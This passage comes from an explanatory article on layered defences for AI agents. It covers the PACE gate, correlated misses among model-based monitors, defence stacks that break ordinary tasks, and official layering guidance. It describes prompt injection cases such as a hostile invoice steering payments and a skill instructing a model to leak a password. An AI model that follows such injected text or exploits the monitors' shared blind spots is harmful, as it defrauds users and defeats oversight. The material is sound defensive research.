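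Path confinement uses a graph of how data has moved during the session. For example, a path could lead from an invoice's text to the payee argument, then to the pay tool and the outgoing payment. If a path connects secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut it. It can cut only connections that belong to the pending call, because earlier calls have already happened, so cutting the path usually means blocking the pending call.

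Effect verification starts from the effects that the tool's schema declares. PACE derives a set of permissions from the user's authenticated request, and text written by the model can't widen those permissions. PACE then tests nine conditions, including whether a permission covers each effect, whether the budget allows it and whether the request is still current.

Each check produces a certificate that a separate verifier can recompute from the session's log:

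- The path certificate establishes that, once the runtime makes the proposed cut, no recorded path leads from secret or untrusted data to the unsafe effect.
- The effect certificate establishes that the user's request authorises every declared effect of the call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay today's invoices from approved suppliers. The name Keller Paper comes from an untrusted invoice, so path confinement proposes to block the payment. Effect verification approves it, because Keller Paper is an approved supplier. If the runtime blocks the call, no guarantee is broken, but Keller Paper isn't paid. If the runtime restores the call, the user's request still authorises the payment, but the untrusted invoice can again influence where money goes. The runtime could also repair a call, for example by replacing an unknown payee with the closest name on the supplier list. The effect certificate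 wouldn't apply to the repaired call, because it covers the original payee.

Li and colleagues therefore describe two versions. PACE-C, the certified version, always keeps the cut and rechecks any call it has changed. PACE-P may restore a blocked call that passes effect verification, and may apply certain repairs without rechecking the call. All the experiments used PACE-P.

Li and colleagues compared PACE-P with earlier defences on 79 combinations of model and attack type, across eight benchmarks and three models. PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 combinations and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it reduced the agents' task completion rate by at most three percentage points compared with no defence. An automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE-P. Because there were only 30 targets, the 95%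 confidence interval for the attacker's success rate against PACE-P still extends to 11.4%.

To find out which parts matter, Li and colleagues tested eight versions on 1,167 cases with a small Qwen model. The full version adds a component that adapts calls so that the gate refuses fewer of them. The table shows five versions on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, another benchmark of agent tasks:

| Version | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
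|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path confinement only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect verification only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Both checks | 0.0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE-P | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

Path confinement prevented attacks by blocking nearly all of the agent's work. On AgentDyn it proposed blocking 5,842 of 6,647 calls, and the agent could finish tasks only because effect verification restored calls that path confinement had blocked. Adding path confinement to effect verification therefore changed very little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own.

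PACE-C can't restore blocked calls, so it would probably complete few of these tasks. The good results are evidence for effect verification, but the version that keeps both guarantees is untested.

### When guarantees add up

Layers that protect against different failures don't make each other stronger. If the sandbox fails to stop 1% of thefts and the payee rule fails to stop 1% of redirected payments, the company has both weaknesses.

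Multiplication is relevant only when an attack has to get past two layers that could each stop it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two checks that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss 0.01% if their misses are independent, but still 1% if they miss the same attacks.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how real checks compare with these extremes, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should be blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action.

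| Pair of checks | Misses of each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual checks' miss rates. For the two models, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the patterns and the model, n is about 2.1. Even four models together were equivalent to only about 1.7 layers when Yang counted every request for human review as a miss. Using models from different developers made little difference.

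Part of the reason may be that some actions are hard for every model to judge, though Yang couldn't establish how much this contributes. Programmers have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study of programs written by twelve language models, in which a majority vote among five gave less than half the reliability gain expected if failures were independent.

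A check's accuracy when used alone is also a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Yang extended the text patterns with rules for cloud services, which reduced their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. When combined with any three of the models, the extended patterns caught no additional cases, because the models already caught the cases that the new rules detected. A company that wants to improve its stack should therefore look at the attacks that get past all its current layers.

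Yang's formal tests of whether patterns and models fail independently were inconclusive, and the pair in the table had only seven joint misses. The original patterns missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, so a check can be fairly independent and still not very useful.

The results also depend on whether a person reviews unclear cases. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if its requests for human review counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. The higher figure applies to a company with nobody to review those requests.

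In this study, no attacker adapted to the checks. An attacker who can experiment will look for inputs that defeat both checks, however rare they are among ordinary attacks. Multiplying the checks' miss rates is more reasonable for failure C, where nobody is searching for such inputs.

### Parts that several layers share

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same component:

| Shared part | Layers that depend on it | How they fail together |
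|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Schema validation, runtime authorisation, origin tracking | A tool call that bypasses the runtime bypasses all three |
| Manifest | Containment, proof before loading | A person approves a malicious addition, and both layers then allow it |
| Supplier list | Every layer that restricts payees to it | An attacker gets onto the list |
| Tool schema | Both of PACE's checks | The schema omits an effect, so neither check considers it |
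| Model | The agent and the judge that reviews its actions | The same text misleads both |

The company can reduce some of these dependencies with little effort. If it puts the whole runtime in an operating-system sandbox, the limits on files and hosts still apply when the runtime has a bug. A separate rule can block every plugin from reading credential files, whatever its manifest declares. The company can also require a second person to approve each supplier added to the supplier list.

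The *BrowseSafe++* tests suggested that having a model check its own actions can still be useful. But Yang's results suggest that a second model adds much less protection than its accuracy implies, so the company shouldn't count it as a full layer.

### When one layer switches off another

A company may add one safeguard layer so it can remove another. Under Metere's verification levels, for instance, a valid proof replaces human approval of a skill's declared calls. This saves time but makes an error in the proof more harmful.

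Suppose an analyser wrongly passes 1% of malicious plugins, and a person wrongly approves 20% of the harmful payments they see. If both checks apply and their errors are independent, 0.2% of attempts by malicious plugins to make a harmful payment succeed. That rises to 1% if plugins that pass the analysis can make payments without approval.

The effect on failure B is worse, because even a correct proof does not protect against a hostile invoice. If the company has no payee rule, switching off the approval raises the attack's success rate from 20% to 100%.

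But people may pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. The company can keep this benefit if each proof replaces only the prompts for the risk it covers. A proof that a script can't reach other files could replace a prompt about file access, but not one about a new payee.

Li and colleagues prove a related limit on what any check before loading can justify. In their example, a skill's code always sends an email written by the model. One version of the skill instructs the model to use a fixed template, while another instructs it to copy a password into the email. The code and the tool's interface are identical. If the evidence gathered before loading leads to the same judgement on both versions, and an attacker can trigger the leak in the malicious version, no sound procedure can use that evidence to remove the run-time check from either. The limit does not apply to evidence that distinguishes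 the two versions, such as a reliable review of the instructions.

### Stacks that break the agent's work

Defences can also interfere with each other by changing text that another defence needs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested 13 defences against prompt injection, alone and in combinations of up to four. These are some of the AgentDojo results with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

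| Defences | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Average time without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 15 seconds |
| Markers around outside text, and a tool filter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 23 seconds |
| Action checker and text cleaner | 0.0% | 50.0% | 935 seconds |
| Text marking, two text cleaners and an action checker | 0.0% | 5.0% | 11 seconds |

No attack succeeded against the last stack, but it completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Its running time was short, probably because most tasks failed early. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences and only 6 to a single defence.

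In one test of a similar combination, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. One defence inserted markers into the title to show that it came from outside. The markers made the title long enough for the text cleaner to examine, and the cleaner removed "Help" as a possible instruction, so the agent wrote only "me". Running the cleaner before inserting the markers solved the problem.

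In the four-defence stack, Chen and colleagues preserved the source of each piece of cleaned text so that later defences could use it. Completion rose from 5% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded. They also turned their repairs into rules that a coding agent could apply to new combinations. Across six such stacks, the rules raised completion from 85.4% to 100% without an attack, and from 71.9% to 87.2% under attack. An operator should therefore retest ordinary tasks whenever a layer is added or moved.

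Attacks written for each complete stack succeeded much more often than the benchmark's fixed ones. They succeeded in 8% of runs against the two-defence stack with the tool filter, 8% against the four-defence stack, and 11% against the action checker and cleaner. But the attacks differed in strength. When Chen and colleagues repeated them without any defence, those written for the two-defence stack succeeded in 18% of runs, those for the four-defence stack in 14%, and those for the action checker and cleaner in 44%. By this measure, the action checker and cleaner stopped the largest share of the attacks written for them, about three quarters, and the four-defence stack stopped the smallest.

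Other studies also suggest that the choice of layers matters more than their number. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to keep a model from revealing secrets. An output filter on its own prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour still leaked secrets, but its worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, while the worst leak with each of those defences alone scored at least 0.9.

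*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined four layers for teams of agents: signed messages, cleaning of text passed between agents, limited privileges and a monitor for unusual behaviour. Together they reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 31.2% to 4.2%. They added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a task with six agents, because signatures and simple filters are fast. The long delays in Chen and colleagues' tests probably come from defences that call a language model many times.

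### Official advice on layering

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, recommends overlapping layers of safeguards, and controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. A central policy service should decide on each request, and agents should use only approved versions of tools. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action.

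The guidance also recommends using agents to check other agents. Several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve those with high stakes.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. It advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

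The two pieces of advice are compatible, but Yang's measurements support the NCSC's emphasis. If the agents that approve a payment use similar models, three votes in favour may provide little more assurance than one. A fixed rule about payees would be a better first layer, with the agents' review as an addition. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises analysing the whole system, since many risks come from interactions between its parts, as Chen and colleagues' results illustrate.

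In September, OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security, announced that it had received the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* as a donation. Under the standard, agent platforms should provide hooks, fixed points where outside software can enforce a policy while the agent runs. A company could then use the same policy with agents from different makers. It would still have to write the policy correctly, and a mistake would affect every agent that uses it.

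The US standards agency NIST plans more detailed advice in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI system, including single agents and teams of agents. On 20 October 2026, the project's page still listed both agent versions as proposals and offered only an outline for predictive AI, so companies can't yet use these overlays to choose their layers.
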